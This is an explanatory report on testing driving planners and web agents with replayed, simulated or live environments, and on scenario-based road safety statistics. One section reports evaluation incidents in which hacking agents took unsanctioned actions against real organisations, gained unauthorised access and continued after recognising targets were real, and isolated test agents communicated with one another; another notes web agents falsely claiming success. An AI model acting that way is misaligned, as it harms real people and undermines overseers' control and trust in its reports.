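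The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge ranks such models by realism. A model receives a short piece of a real recording and simulates the continuation many times. The organisers then compare the simulated runs with what really happened, using features such as speed, distance to other road users and position on the road.

The comparison uses the likelihood of the recorded outcome under the model. If the distance between two cars falls in the same range as in the recording in 8 of 32 simulated runs, the model assigns the real outcome a probability of about 0.25. If that happens in only one run, the probability is about 0.03 and the model scores worse. Likelihood is a fairer measure than distance from the recorded path, because a driver who turned left might reasonably have gone straight on, and a good model should allow for both.

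Hagedorn and colleagues compiled published results from the 2024 challenge, in which SMART scored 0.76 for realism and IDM scored 0.62. SMART's advantage came mostly from keeping its cars in the right places on the map, for which it scored 0.86 and IDM scored 0.56. The scores were much closer for interactions between road users (0.80 and 0.72) and the same for the motion of individual vehicles. The overall gap is therefore a weaker guide than it seems to how SMART's cars would respond to an unusual planner.

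### Realistic traffic that doesn't react

Another limitation of the challenge is that its rules let one model control every vehicle, including the one that would be the tested car. In the notation of the first section, the model provides both π and q. It can make the tested car and the traffic avoid each other because it decides what both will do. In a planner test, someone else's software drives the tested car, and the traffic model has to respond to whatever the car does. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is meant to address this limitation.

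Log replay reproduces recorded traffic exactly but does not react to the tested car. Bergamini and colleagues measured realism by how far the simulated cars ended up from their recorded positions, and reactivity by how often a moving car avoided a stationary one placed in its way. Replay had a position error of zero and never avoided the stationary car. SimNet's cars were off by an average of 3 metres after five seconds but avoided the stationary car in 97% of scenes.

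ReactSim-Bench tests reactivity with altered versions of nuPlan recordings.

1. Pick scenes in which other vehicles are close enough to interact with the recorded car.
2. Run a learned planner 16 times in each scene, with its route removed and extra randomness, to produce different paths for that car.
3. Discard paths that stay too close to the recording, leave the road, break the limits of a car's motion or cause too little interaction.
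4. Have people check the rest and keep one path per scene, provided that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a crash.
5. Make the car follow the chosen path for eight seconds while the traffic model controls the other road users.

The result is 2,636 scenes. In 937 of them the car mainly changes its speed, in 900 it moves sideways, for instance into another lane, and in 799 it takes a different direction. When the researchers replayed the recorded traffic around the altered car, at least one collision occurred in 83% of the scenes. The researchers chose paths that would cause conflict, so this figure isn't the rate of false collisions in ordinary log replay.

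The table compares six learned models. The first two columns of numbers follow the rules of the Waymo challenge, in which one model controls everyone in the scene. The last column comes from the altered scenes and counts only collisions for which the simulated driver was at fault.

| Traffic model | Average distance from recording | Collisions per scene, model drives everyone | Collisions per scene, altered car |
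|---|---|---|---|
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| Log replay | 0 m | – | 0.983 |

All six learned models react to some extent, and SMART had 86% fewer collisions than replay. But the models rank differently in the first and last columns, with a rank correlation of 0.6. MTR, for example, strayed furthest from the recordings, yet had almost as few collisions with the altered car as the best three.

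Zhang and colleagues also mention that CATK was more realistic than SMART but slightly less reactive. The difference in reactivity is too small to matter, at about two collisions in 2,636 scenes. MTR's result also needs some caution, because some of its escapes may have been physically impossible. Its vehicles turned more sharply than the benchmark's limit for a real vehicle in 14% of steps, compared with 5% for SMART.

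In one scene, the altered car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the recording. When CTG controls the approaching car, that car stays close to its recorded path and hits the altered car. With CATK it slows down, but not enough, and with TrajTok it brakes in time.

How often the model updates its plans can affect reactivity and realism differently. Zhang and colleagues found that updating more than once a second generally helped vehicles react. Earlier work on the Waymo challenge found that updating less than once every two seconds improved realism, because errors can build up with each update.

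ReactSim-Bench also keeps one side of the interaction fixed, since the altered car follows its chosen path whatever the traffic does. A real planner would often brake too, so the collision counts probably overstate how often these models would crash into a competent planner. The benchmark also can't show that the vehicles react as people would, because there are no recordings of real drivers responding to the altered path. A model whose drivers always gave way could do well on the collision counts and still make a reckless planner look safe.

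### Two kinds of learned traffic, two results

Hagedorn and colleagues tested 13 planners in nuPlan with SMART controlling the traffic. Almost all scored lower than with IDM traffic. On the standard set of scenes, planners trained by imitation lost an average of 5.2 points, planners that combine learning with rules lost 3.3, and purely rule-based planners lost 2.0. On a harder set, the average losses were 2.8, 4.8 and 4.5 points, respectively.

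They conclude that IDM traffic distorts the rankings as well as the scores, but their table gives little support for the claim about rankings. The rank correlation between the 13 planners' scores in IDM and SMART traffic is 0.99 on the standard scenes and 0.98 on the hard ones. CaRL, which had tied with two others on the standard scenes, moved one point ahead of them, and a few planners with adjacent ranks swapped places. A developer choosing a planner would have made nearly the same choice with either kind of traffic.

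The differences were much larger in crowded lane changes. CaRL's score fell from 66 with IDM traffic to 29 with SMART traffic, and two other learned planners fell from 61 to zero. The IDM planner fell only from 63 to 53, partly because rule-based planners tended to give up on the lane change instead of forcing it. But there were only ten such scenes, and the researchers say a safe lane change was often impossible with SMART traffic.

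A month later, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tried the same thing with a diffusion model and got a different result. Both papers used the hard set, so their scores are easy to compare.

| Planner | IDM traffic (Hagedorn) | SMART traffic (Hagedorn) | IDM traffic (Peng) | Diffusion traffic (Peng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, rules | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid, mostly rules | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
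| IDM, rules | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| Diffusion Planner, learned | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF, learned | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| GC-PGP, learned | 43 | 41 | 43 | 46 |
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two teams' scores with IDM traffic agree to within about a point, so the differences between their scores with learned traffic must come mainly from the traffic models. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points with SMART traffic but loses to it by 9 with nuPlan-R's. The rank correlation between the six planners' results under the two kinds of learned traffic is only about 0.5.

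Peng and colleagues say that their benchmark gives a fairer picture of how well learned planners interact. That may be true, but the last row of the table suggests another possibility, that the benchmark's traffic stays close to the recording. The recorded human drive is a fixed path that can't brake or swerve, so it scores well only if the surrounding traffic does roughly what it did on the day. On a random set of scenes, it scored 94 in nuPlan-R, compared with 76 in IDM traffic. It also scored 94 in pure log replay on nuPlan's standard scenes.

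nuPlan-R's traffic therefore seems to stay close to the recordings. Part of the reason is that only some of it reacts. For each scene, the system picks the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, based on distance, relative speed and direction, and the rest repeat the log. Planners that learned from recorded traffic would probably find this more familiar than either IDM or SMART.

It is hard to say which traffic is better. Human drivers got through these scenes, so if their recorded drives score badly in a simulation, something is wrong with the simulation. But SMART's vehicles might do something sensible that differs from the recording, and a recorded human drive would then lose points because it can't respond. Both teams showed that their traffic was more realistic than IDM, but neither compared its planner scores with driving on real roads.

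The hard scenes also put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because earlier researchers had chosen the scenes where it scored lowest. On the random scenes, it still led Diffusion Planner in nuPlan-R, by 90.6 to 88.5, but its lead had been more than eight points with IDM traffic.

### Scores that reward copying the recorded driver

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* that some of these score changes come from the scoring rules. A benchmark may penalise a planner for straying from the recorded path even in closed-loop tests. That path becomes harder to follow as traffic becomes more reactive, so the penalties grow even if the driving is just as good.

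They tested their own planner on 150 recorded scenes from Waymo's data, with IDM traffic and 25 rules. Two of the rules compare the car with the log. One counts a violation whenever the car is more than 2.4 metres from its recorded position. A replay of the human drive gets 100% on both by definition.

Their planner scored 10.1 percentage points below the human drive on these two rules. On 16 rules about safety and traffic law, the average difference was 0.04 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 points worse to 0.52 better. Averaged over all 25 rules, the planner scored lower than the human drive in 44 scenes and higher in 32. On the 16 safety and legal rules, it scored lower in 30 scenes and higher in 34, and the remaining scenes were close to a tie.

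This shows that such rules can make a good planner look worse. But the planner also had some real faults that the averages don't show. It left the drivable surface and broke the speed limit more often than the human had, each by about two points.

However, the argument is a weak explanation for the changes in nuPlan scores. Hajieghrary and colleagues call it a partial explanation, but they also checked nuPlan's closed-loop score, which Hagedorn's and Peng's teams both used, and found no rule that compares the car's position with the log. They also never ran their planner in learned traffic, so they couldn't measure whether the penalty grows as traffic becomes more reactive. They recommend reporting how closely a planner follows the human driver separately from how well it drives, which is still sensible for other benchmarks.

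### Reasons to keep replaying the log

Replayed traffic can cause false collisions and hide faults, but some benchmarks still use it. In DriveE2E, a closed-loop benchmark for planners that work from camera images, the other road users do exactly what real people did, and every planner meets the same movements on every run.

Real behaviour is the stronger of replay's two advantages. In ReactSim-Bench, replayed vehicles exceeded the limit for plausible acceleration in 0.16% of steps, compared with 9.7% for SMART's vehicles, and they left the road less often. A recording can also include a driver who double-parks or hesitates at an empty junction, without anyone having to design a model that produces such behaviour in the right proportions.

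Exact repeatability is a less distinctive advantage of recordings, because some reactive traffic has it too. Hagedorn and colleagues made SMART always choose the most probable motion, so the same planner gets the same result each time. This removes some variety, since real drivers don't always do the most likely thing. The result also depends on the trained version of SMART, so retraining it could change every planner's score, while a recording stays the same.

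Replay is also less of a problem in short tests. In the opening example, the slower car falls only 8 metres behind its recorded position in four seconds, the length of a NAVSIM test, and the car behind hasn't reached it yet. The problem grows with the length of the drive and with how much the planner differs from the human driver.

Some methods keep part of the recording. *MixSim* (2023) infers the route each recorded driver took, then has a learned model drive that route while responding to what happens. A driver who left by the motorway exit still does so, but can brake for the tested car on the way. nuPlan-R mixes reacting and replayed vehicles, though a replayed car can still hit a reacting one that has left its recorded path.

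Developers can also test the planner in more than one kind of traffic, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does with replayed, IDM and SMART traffic in nuPlan. Differences between the results help locate the fault. If collisions from behind disappear once the following cars can brake, most of them were probably artifacts of the replay. If the planner no longer pulls away at junctions once the other cars can wait for it, it was probably relying on the recorded cars' movements to decide when to go.

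## Web agents: frozen copies, simulated services and the live internet

Web agents are language models that click and type their way through websites. They should be easier to test than driving planners, because a website is software, while other drivers are hard to copy. An evaluator with a working copy of a site can restart it from the same state as often as she likes, and the copy responds to whatever the agent does. But the real sites belong to other people, who redesign them, change their content and often try to keep programs out. Evaluators can save pages from the real sites, build working copies, or send the agent onto the live internet.

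### Saved pages, working copies and live sites

Mind2Web (2023) tests agents on saved web pages. Researchers recorded the steps crowd workers took to carry out tasks on 137 real websites, according to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026). The agent sees one saved page at a time, and the evaluator compares its next action with the recorded one. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent can't explore the site and can only follow the recorded route. If the crowd worker chose a flight's date before its destination, an agent that fills in the destination first gets no credit for that step.

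WebArena (2023) provides working copies of an online shop, its back office, a forum, the code-hosting site GitLab, a map and Wikipedia. *WAREX* (2025) describes them as Dockerised, so each runs in a software package that the evaluator can discard and restart from scratch. The agent can take any route through each of the benchmark's 812 tasks. If a task is a question, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. For other tasks, the program inspects the final state of the site or its database, as *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) explains.

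Online-Mind2Web, which Xue and colleagues introduced, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites.

| | Mind2Web (saved pages) | WebArena (working copies) | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can reset | Everything | The sites and their data | The browser, but not the sites |
| What changes between runs | The agent's choices | The agent's choices, plus anything an earlier run left behind if nobody resets the copy | The agent's choices, the sites' content and design, and whether they let the agent in |
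| What the agent can affect | Nothing | The copy's data | Real sites and the people who use them |

When the task is to look something up, a copied site loses little of how the live site would respond to the agent's actions, because a product page shows much the same thing whatever the visitor did before. The copy loses more when the task involves other people. For example, nobody will answer a question that an agent posts on WebArena's forum.

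A copy of a website lets agents take actions that nobody would want to repeat hundreds of times on the real site, such as placing orders or deleting code. Live tests seem mostly to avoid such actions. Steel.dev, a company that sells browsers for AI agents, publishes the leaderboard *Online-Mind2Web*, whose example tasks include finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County above a certain salary and opening the reviews of a beef recipe.

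### From 90% to 61%

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. Xue and colleagues ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web instead. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled any disagreement.

| Agent | Success, judged by people | Success, judged by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% |
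| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% |

SeeAct dates from early 2024, and three of the newer agents did no better. With 300 tasks, the standard error of a 30% success rate is about 2.6 points, so the test is too small to rank the bottom four agents, but it rules out a large improvement over SeeAct.

WebVoyager's sites are live too, so the fall from about 90% to 61% isn't a gap between frozen and live tests. It is partly because WebVoyager's tasks are easier. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% on Online-Mind2Web. Agents also did much worse on longer tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, their average success fell by 31.6 points between tasks that take a person up to five steps and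 tasks of six to ten steps, and by another 15.4 points for longer ones.

WebVoyager's scoring was also too generous. Its automatic judge reads the agent's final answer, and agents sometimes claimed to have found things they hadn't. GPT-4o, used as the judge, agreed with people only 74% of the time.

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, an automatic judge, to replace it. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded. The version shown in the table agreed with people on 85.7% of runs and ranked the same three agents at the top in the same order as people did. But it scored Claude Computer Use 3.7 nine points lower than people did and Operator only three points lower, which more than doubled the gap between the two agents.

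### Results in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of Online-Mind2Web tasks using only screenshots, compared with 70.9% for the agent in the company's Atlas browser. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of WebArena. The two benchmarks have different tasks and scoring, so these results don't show that live websites are easier for agents than simulated ones.

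Developers also use different judges for the same benchmark. According to Steel.dev's April 2026 leaderboard, the company Browser Use claims 97.0% with a judge it built itself, and OpenAI's underlying data aren't public. The leaderboard also lists human and automatic scores for four agents from 2025, reported by Yutori, which makes the first one listed.

| Agent | Judged by people | Judged by WebJudge |
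|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The rank correlation between the human scores and WebJudge's automatic scores is only 0.4. Claude 4.5 ranks last by human score but second by WebJudge score, while the other three agents stay in the same order. A developer who compares one agent's human score with another's automatic score could easily misjudge the gap between them by more than ten points.

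Researchers at Princeton University ran their own 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), using 12 models and two scaffolds (the software that turns a model's output into clicks and typing). The best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold. On Princeton's public leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, the same model scores 32.0% in the other scaffold, so the scaffold changed the result by ten points. Each figure comes from a single run. Princeton has since paused adding new models, so its results can't confirm the newer scores above 90%.

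### The same agents on frozen and live sites

Checking whether a frozen test predicts live results requires running the same agents on both. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, did this with small agents trained on MiniWeb, a set of 65 invented websites. They compared training on short, separate skills (such as setting a price filter) with training on whole tasks. Both agents used the same planner, which gives the trained model one short step at a time.

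| Test | Trained on whole tasks | Trained on skills |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWeb, sites not used in training | 47.8% | 58.1% |
| WebArena-Lite, 154 tasks on copies | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| WebVoyager, live | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live | 23.2% | 33.9% |

The agent trained on skills scored higher on all four tests, but only its lead on Online-Mind2Web is clearly too large to be chance after correction for multiple comparisons. A developer who had used only WebArena-Lite would have had little reason to prefer either agent. The same is true of WebVoyager, which uses live sites, so the choice of tasks seems to matter at least as much here as whether the sites are live.

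The same experiments show the limits of testing skills separately. Before the researchers added the planner, training raised the model's success on single skills by 24.9 points on sites it hadn't seen, but lowered its success on whole tasks in WebArena-Lite from 27.1% to 20.3%. The short training examples had apparently taught it to stop early, since it took an average of 16 steps per task instead of 29.

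### Why live scores go out of date

When Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks about two years after its publication, 47% were impossible or had outdated recorded steps. Their replacement benchmark, *Online-Mind2Web*, has also needed updates. According to its Hugging Face page, the team changed 36 of the 300 tasks in November 2025, seven months after the paper, because some no longer worked and others were on sites that had begun to demand a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

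Other researchers remove tasks that no longer work, but they don't all remove the same ones. *RMSWeb* (2026) left out 55 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks because changing their dates couldn't make them work again. Pham-Dinh and colleagues kept 536 of the 643, and 280 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web. An agent that can solve 400 WebVoyager tasks, none of them among those removed, would score 62% on the full set, 68% on the *RMSWeb* set and 75% on Pham-Dinh and colleagues' set.

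Some sites block the agent before it can do anything. This happened on 31 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks in the best run in *Avenir-Web* (2026). The researchers chose not to bypass the blocks and counted these tasks as failures, so even a perfect agent could have scored at most 89.7%. OpenAI's 92.8% is above that limit, so either the sites let its agent in or its set of tasks contained fewer sites that block agents.

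Testing itself can make the blocks worse. Sites often flagged the *Avenir-Web* researchers' network addresses because debugging required repeated visits. Pham-Dinh and colleagues also met more bot checks as they sent more requests. A site's response to the fiftieth run may therefore depend on the previous 49. Defences can also change without warning. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) excluded a task because Tripadvisor had restricted automated access.

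A site may also be open to one research team and closed to another, or show different content in different countries. In *WebFovea* (2026), 16 of 100 live tasks used sites that the researchers couldn't reach from their network. In another 13, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition, such as measuring global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. The paper recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, which would at least show whether a mismatch came from the agent or the website.

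Evaluators can miss that a site has blocked an agent, because the server may report that it delivered the page when it sent only a notice refusing access. The agent may then fail for no obvious reason. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) found that a combination of simple checks catches 86% of unusable responses and wrongly flags about 5% of usable ones.

GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and GPT-5.2 scored 65.8%. OpenAI tested them on different dates and warns that the scores also reflect changes in its search system and in the "state of the internet". Rerunning the old model on the same day as the new one would remove most of this uncertainty but roughly double the cost.

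### Frozen copies need repairs too

*WebChoreArena* (2025) uses WebArena's frozen copies of websites for tasks that involve collecting a lot of information, because listings and review counts on real sites change too often for a reference answer to stay correct. A frozen copy can still give wrong scores. Xue and colleagues cite results in which both people and WebArena's rules judged the same runs.

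| Model | Success, judged by people | Success, judged by WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The rules missed many successes, and missed more for the better models. They also scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although human graders put GPT-4o nine points ahead. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes such misses as common in rule-based web tests. *Environment Maps* (2026) tried custom scoring programs like WebArena's and found the opposite error, with the programs passing some runs in which the agent had made things up.

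WebArena-Verified is an attempt to fix this. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), its makers audited the tasks and reference answers, replaced the scoring with deterministic programs and put the data under version control. The scoring programs inspect a record of the network traffic to check what the agent sent to the site.

Even these copies don't always run. *Web$hell* (2026) skipped 23 of the 812 tasks because its researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data. *WAREX* left out all of the original benchmark's map tasks because of setup problems, which reduced the total to 660. Different teams can therefore report percentages of different task sets on a frozen benchmark, just as they can on a live one.

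*WebAnything* (2026) automates building and checking copies of websites. Software reconstructs a working environment from a real site and freezes it. A separate verifier then compares the frozen version with evidence collected from the original. Where the two differ, the system repairs the copy or recaptures that part of the site, then freezes and checks the result again. The finished environments support 12,984 tasks that the system has run and accepted. However, the verifier can only check behaviour for which it has evidence, and the copy will stop matching the site when the site is next redesigned.

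Scoring programs also need testing on real agents' mistakes. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested MiniWeb's scoring programs on 549 cases made from human demonstrations, some complete, some cut short and some empty. The programs were right 98.9% of the time. When people audited 120 runs by agents, the programs were right 88.9% of the time.

### Simulated services

Many agents also use online services directly through APIs, the interfaces that let one program request data or actions from another. ToolBench tested agents on real APIs, but frequent changes often made those APIs unusable, as *LiveMCPBench* (2025) notes. If a service disappears, every task that depends on it becomes impossible, and an agent's score falls even though the agent hasn't changed. For example, if each task needs three services and each service independently works 90% of the time, even a perfect agent can complete only about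 73% of the tasks.

*StableToolBench* (2024) puts a virtual server between the agent and the services. The server handles each call as follows.

1. Look for a saved response to the same call, with the same tool and the same arguments.
2. If there is none, call the real service.
3. If the real service doesn't work, have a language model make up a response.
4. Save the response, real or invented, and return it whenever an agent makes the same call again.

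This protects the test from outages, and agents tested months apart get identical responses to identical calls. But if the language model makes up a hotel price, the server gives that price to every later agent that makes the same call. An agent that writes the hotel's name slightly differently triggers a new call and may get a price that contradicts the first.

Each saved response also depends only on the agent's latest action, not on the history of earlier actions. This doesn't matter when the agent looks up a country's capital. But if it lists its bookings, makes a new one and lists them again, the second list will be the same as the first. OpenAI's simulator for coding tools reduced this problem by running commands on an actual copy of the code.

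*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) uses a language model trained to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs, with further training on about 110,000 examples from the earlier benchmark. The paper tests the simulator by comparing agents' results on the simulated services with their results on the real ones. This is more informative than judging whether responses look realistic, but it can't be done for services that no longer exist, where a simulator is most needed.

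### When tests reach real people

An agent's actions in a live test have real effects, which makes the test both realistic and dangerous. In July 2026, two organisations discovered that agents in their hacking tests had acted against real targets.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

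AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't complete the task without going beyond its intended scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond their scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

In a different mistake, Anthropic told models in its prompts that they had no internet access, when a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. In four of these runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website.

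The three models reacted differently to signs that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, while an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison. It is also hard to infer deployment behaviour from these runs, because the evaluators had wrongly told the models that nothing they could reach was real. AISI likewise can't say how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

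AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring during runs. For ordinary web agents, evaluators can avoid much of the risk by testing purchases, messages and deletions on copies of websites and using live sites only to look things up.

The incidents also raise a statistical problem, because separate runs may influence one another. In AISI's test, later agents found and used what an agent in another run had left behind. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated test agents at OpenAI had communicated with one another.

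The formula for random error in the first section assumes independent runs. If the outcomes of any two of n runs have a correlation of c, the variance of their average is larger by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × c.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. If the correlation between runs were just 0.1, the variance would be 5.2 times as large, so the 43 runs would be as informative as about eight independent ones and the standard error would be about 14 points. MiniWeb prevents runs from influencing one another by storing each run's changes separately on top of the same starting data, but no evaluator can do that with the live internet.

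## Road safety: adding up risk scenario by scenario

Web agents fail often enough that a few hundred live runs can give a rough failure rate. Fatal crashes are far too rare to measure this way. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses a figure of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe.

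Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF).

A fleet that is only as safe as human drivers has F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is at least that safe, its clean record has to be so long that a fleet with the human death rate would have at most a 5% chance of matching it. Setting e^(−nF) = 0.05 gives

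n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so most such fleets would fail the test. Estimating a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

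*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, objects that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build an autonomous car without good reasons to expect it to be safe, so the useful question is how much the miles driven add to those reasons. Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and leaves a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the confidence rises to almost 99%. If it had started at 50%, it would reach only 89%. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting confidence, most of which has to come from tests of particular situations.

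### The sum and its terms

Scenario-based testing divides driving into situations such as a car cutting in from the next lane or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The total risk is

risk per mile = Σₛ fₛ × pₛ × cₛ

where fₛ is how often scenario s occurs per mile, pₛ is the chance of a crash when it does, and cₛ is the average harm in such a crash. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, explain where the terms come from. Recordings from vehicles that drive long distances supply the frequencies. Simulations supply the crash probabilities and the likely injuries, and tests on tracks and roads check the simulations.

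Here is an invented example with two scenarios.

| Scenario | Times per 1,000 miles | Crashes per million occurrences | Chance that a crash causes serious injury | Serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | 10 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| A pedestrian steps out | 1 | 20 | 50% | 1.0 |

The pedestrian scenario is ten times rarer but contributes twice as much risk. Dividing the risk by scenario also saves a lot of driving. By the same calculation as before, 300,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash are enough to show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is no more than ten per million cut-ins. A car on the road would have to drive 30 million miles to encounter that many.

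A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite" and describe European projects that link separate scenario databases to cover more of them. A bigger database should leave fewer gaps, but it is hard to estimate from the database alone how much is still missing.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes in Chandler

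Waymo tried to measure the middle term, the chance of a crash, in the most severe cases available. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put the company's driving software into simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service.

1. They gathered information on every fatal crash in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They excluded those that Waymo's cars wouldn't face, for example because they happened outside the service's operating conditions, as Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) explains. This left 72 crashes.
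2. They used police records to reconstruct how each vehicle moved before the impact.
3. They labelled the road user whose unexpected move began the conflict as the initiator, and the one who had to react as the responder.
4. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software and simulated the crash again.

The simulations covered 52 initiators and 39 responders. The counts for responders below follow from the published percentages.

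| Role of the automated car | Crash prevented | Crash less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

9to5Google quotes Waymo's explanation that the software achieved its perfect score in the initiator role through competent driving and "obeying the rules of the road". The score is not very surprising, because a car that never speeds or runs a red light removes the cause of many fatal crashes before anyone has to react. The result shows that the software doesn't repeat these human errors, but not whether it makes errors of its own.

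The responder cases are harder because the other party still makes the dangerous move. The simulation uses log replay for that party, taking its movements from the reconstructed crash. Replay is more defensible here than in ordinary traffic, since a driver who didn't react to the original car may well not have reacted to a different one. But in all three unchanged cases, a car was hit from behind, and some of the following drivers might have responded to a car that slowed down earlier or more gently.

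Timing is a bigger difficulty. Suppose the original driver was 200 metres from a junction, travelling at 25 metres per second, and arrived after eight seconds, just as another car ran the red light. An automated car that keeps to a limit of 20 metres per second arrives after ten seconds. If the other car crosses at its recorded moment, it is gone before the automated car arrives, and the simulation shows a prevented crash. Counting that as a success would credit the automated car for luck, because another driver could just as easily run the light two seconds later. Scanlon and colleagues developed a method to align the simulated drive with the reconstructed crash, and the results for responders depend on how well it works. They also acknowledge that a single simulation based on police records is uncertain.

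A follow-up study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, examined whether a good human driver would have avoided these crashes too. It compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the source of danger, which no real driver does. It left out cars struck from behind. The software entered a conflict in 16 simulations and avoided a collision in 12 of them, while the human model avoided ten. A difference of two crashes is far too small to show which is better at emergency manoeuvres.

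The human model also started with the speed and position the automated car had before the conflict, so the comparison covers only the final reaction. If the two studies used the same 39 responder cases, then 20 of the 32 prevented crashes never became conflicts. Most of the benefit would then come from how the car drove beforehand, which is also the part most sensitive to how the timing was aligned.

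A more basic limit is that a crash log contains only the situations in which people crashed. If human drivers crash ten times in a million left turns across traffic, an automated driver could avoid all ten crashes but have 30 new ones among the 999,990 turns that people completed safely, perhaps because it misreads reflections on wet roads. Replaying the crash log would suggest that it prevents every crash, when it would actually triple the number. To find the new crashes, evaluators also have to test it in ordinary driving.

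### Testing sensing, decisions and action separately

Even one scenario has an enormous number of variations. *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety* (Weber, Frerichs and Eberle) cites an estimate by Amersbach and Winner that a cut-in has about 8 × 10²³ versions when speed, distance, weather and other conditions can each take several values. A computer running a billion simulations a second would need about 25 million years to run them all.

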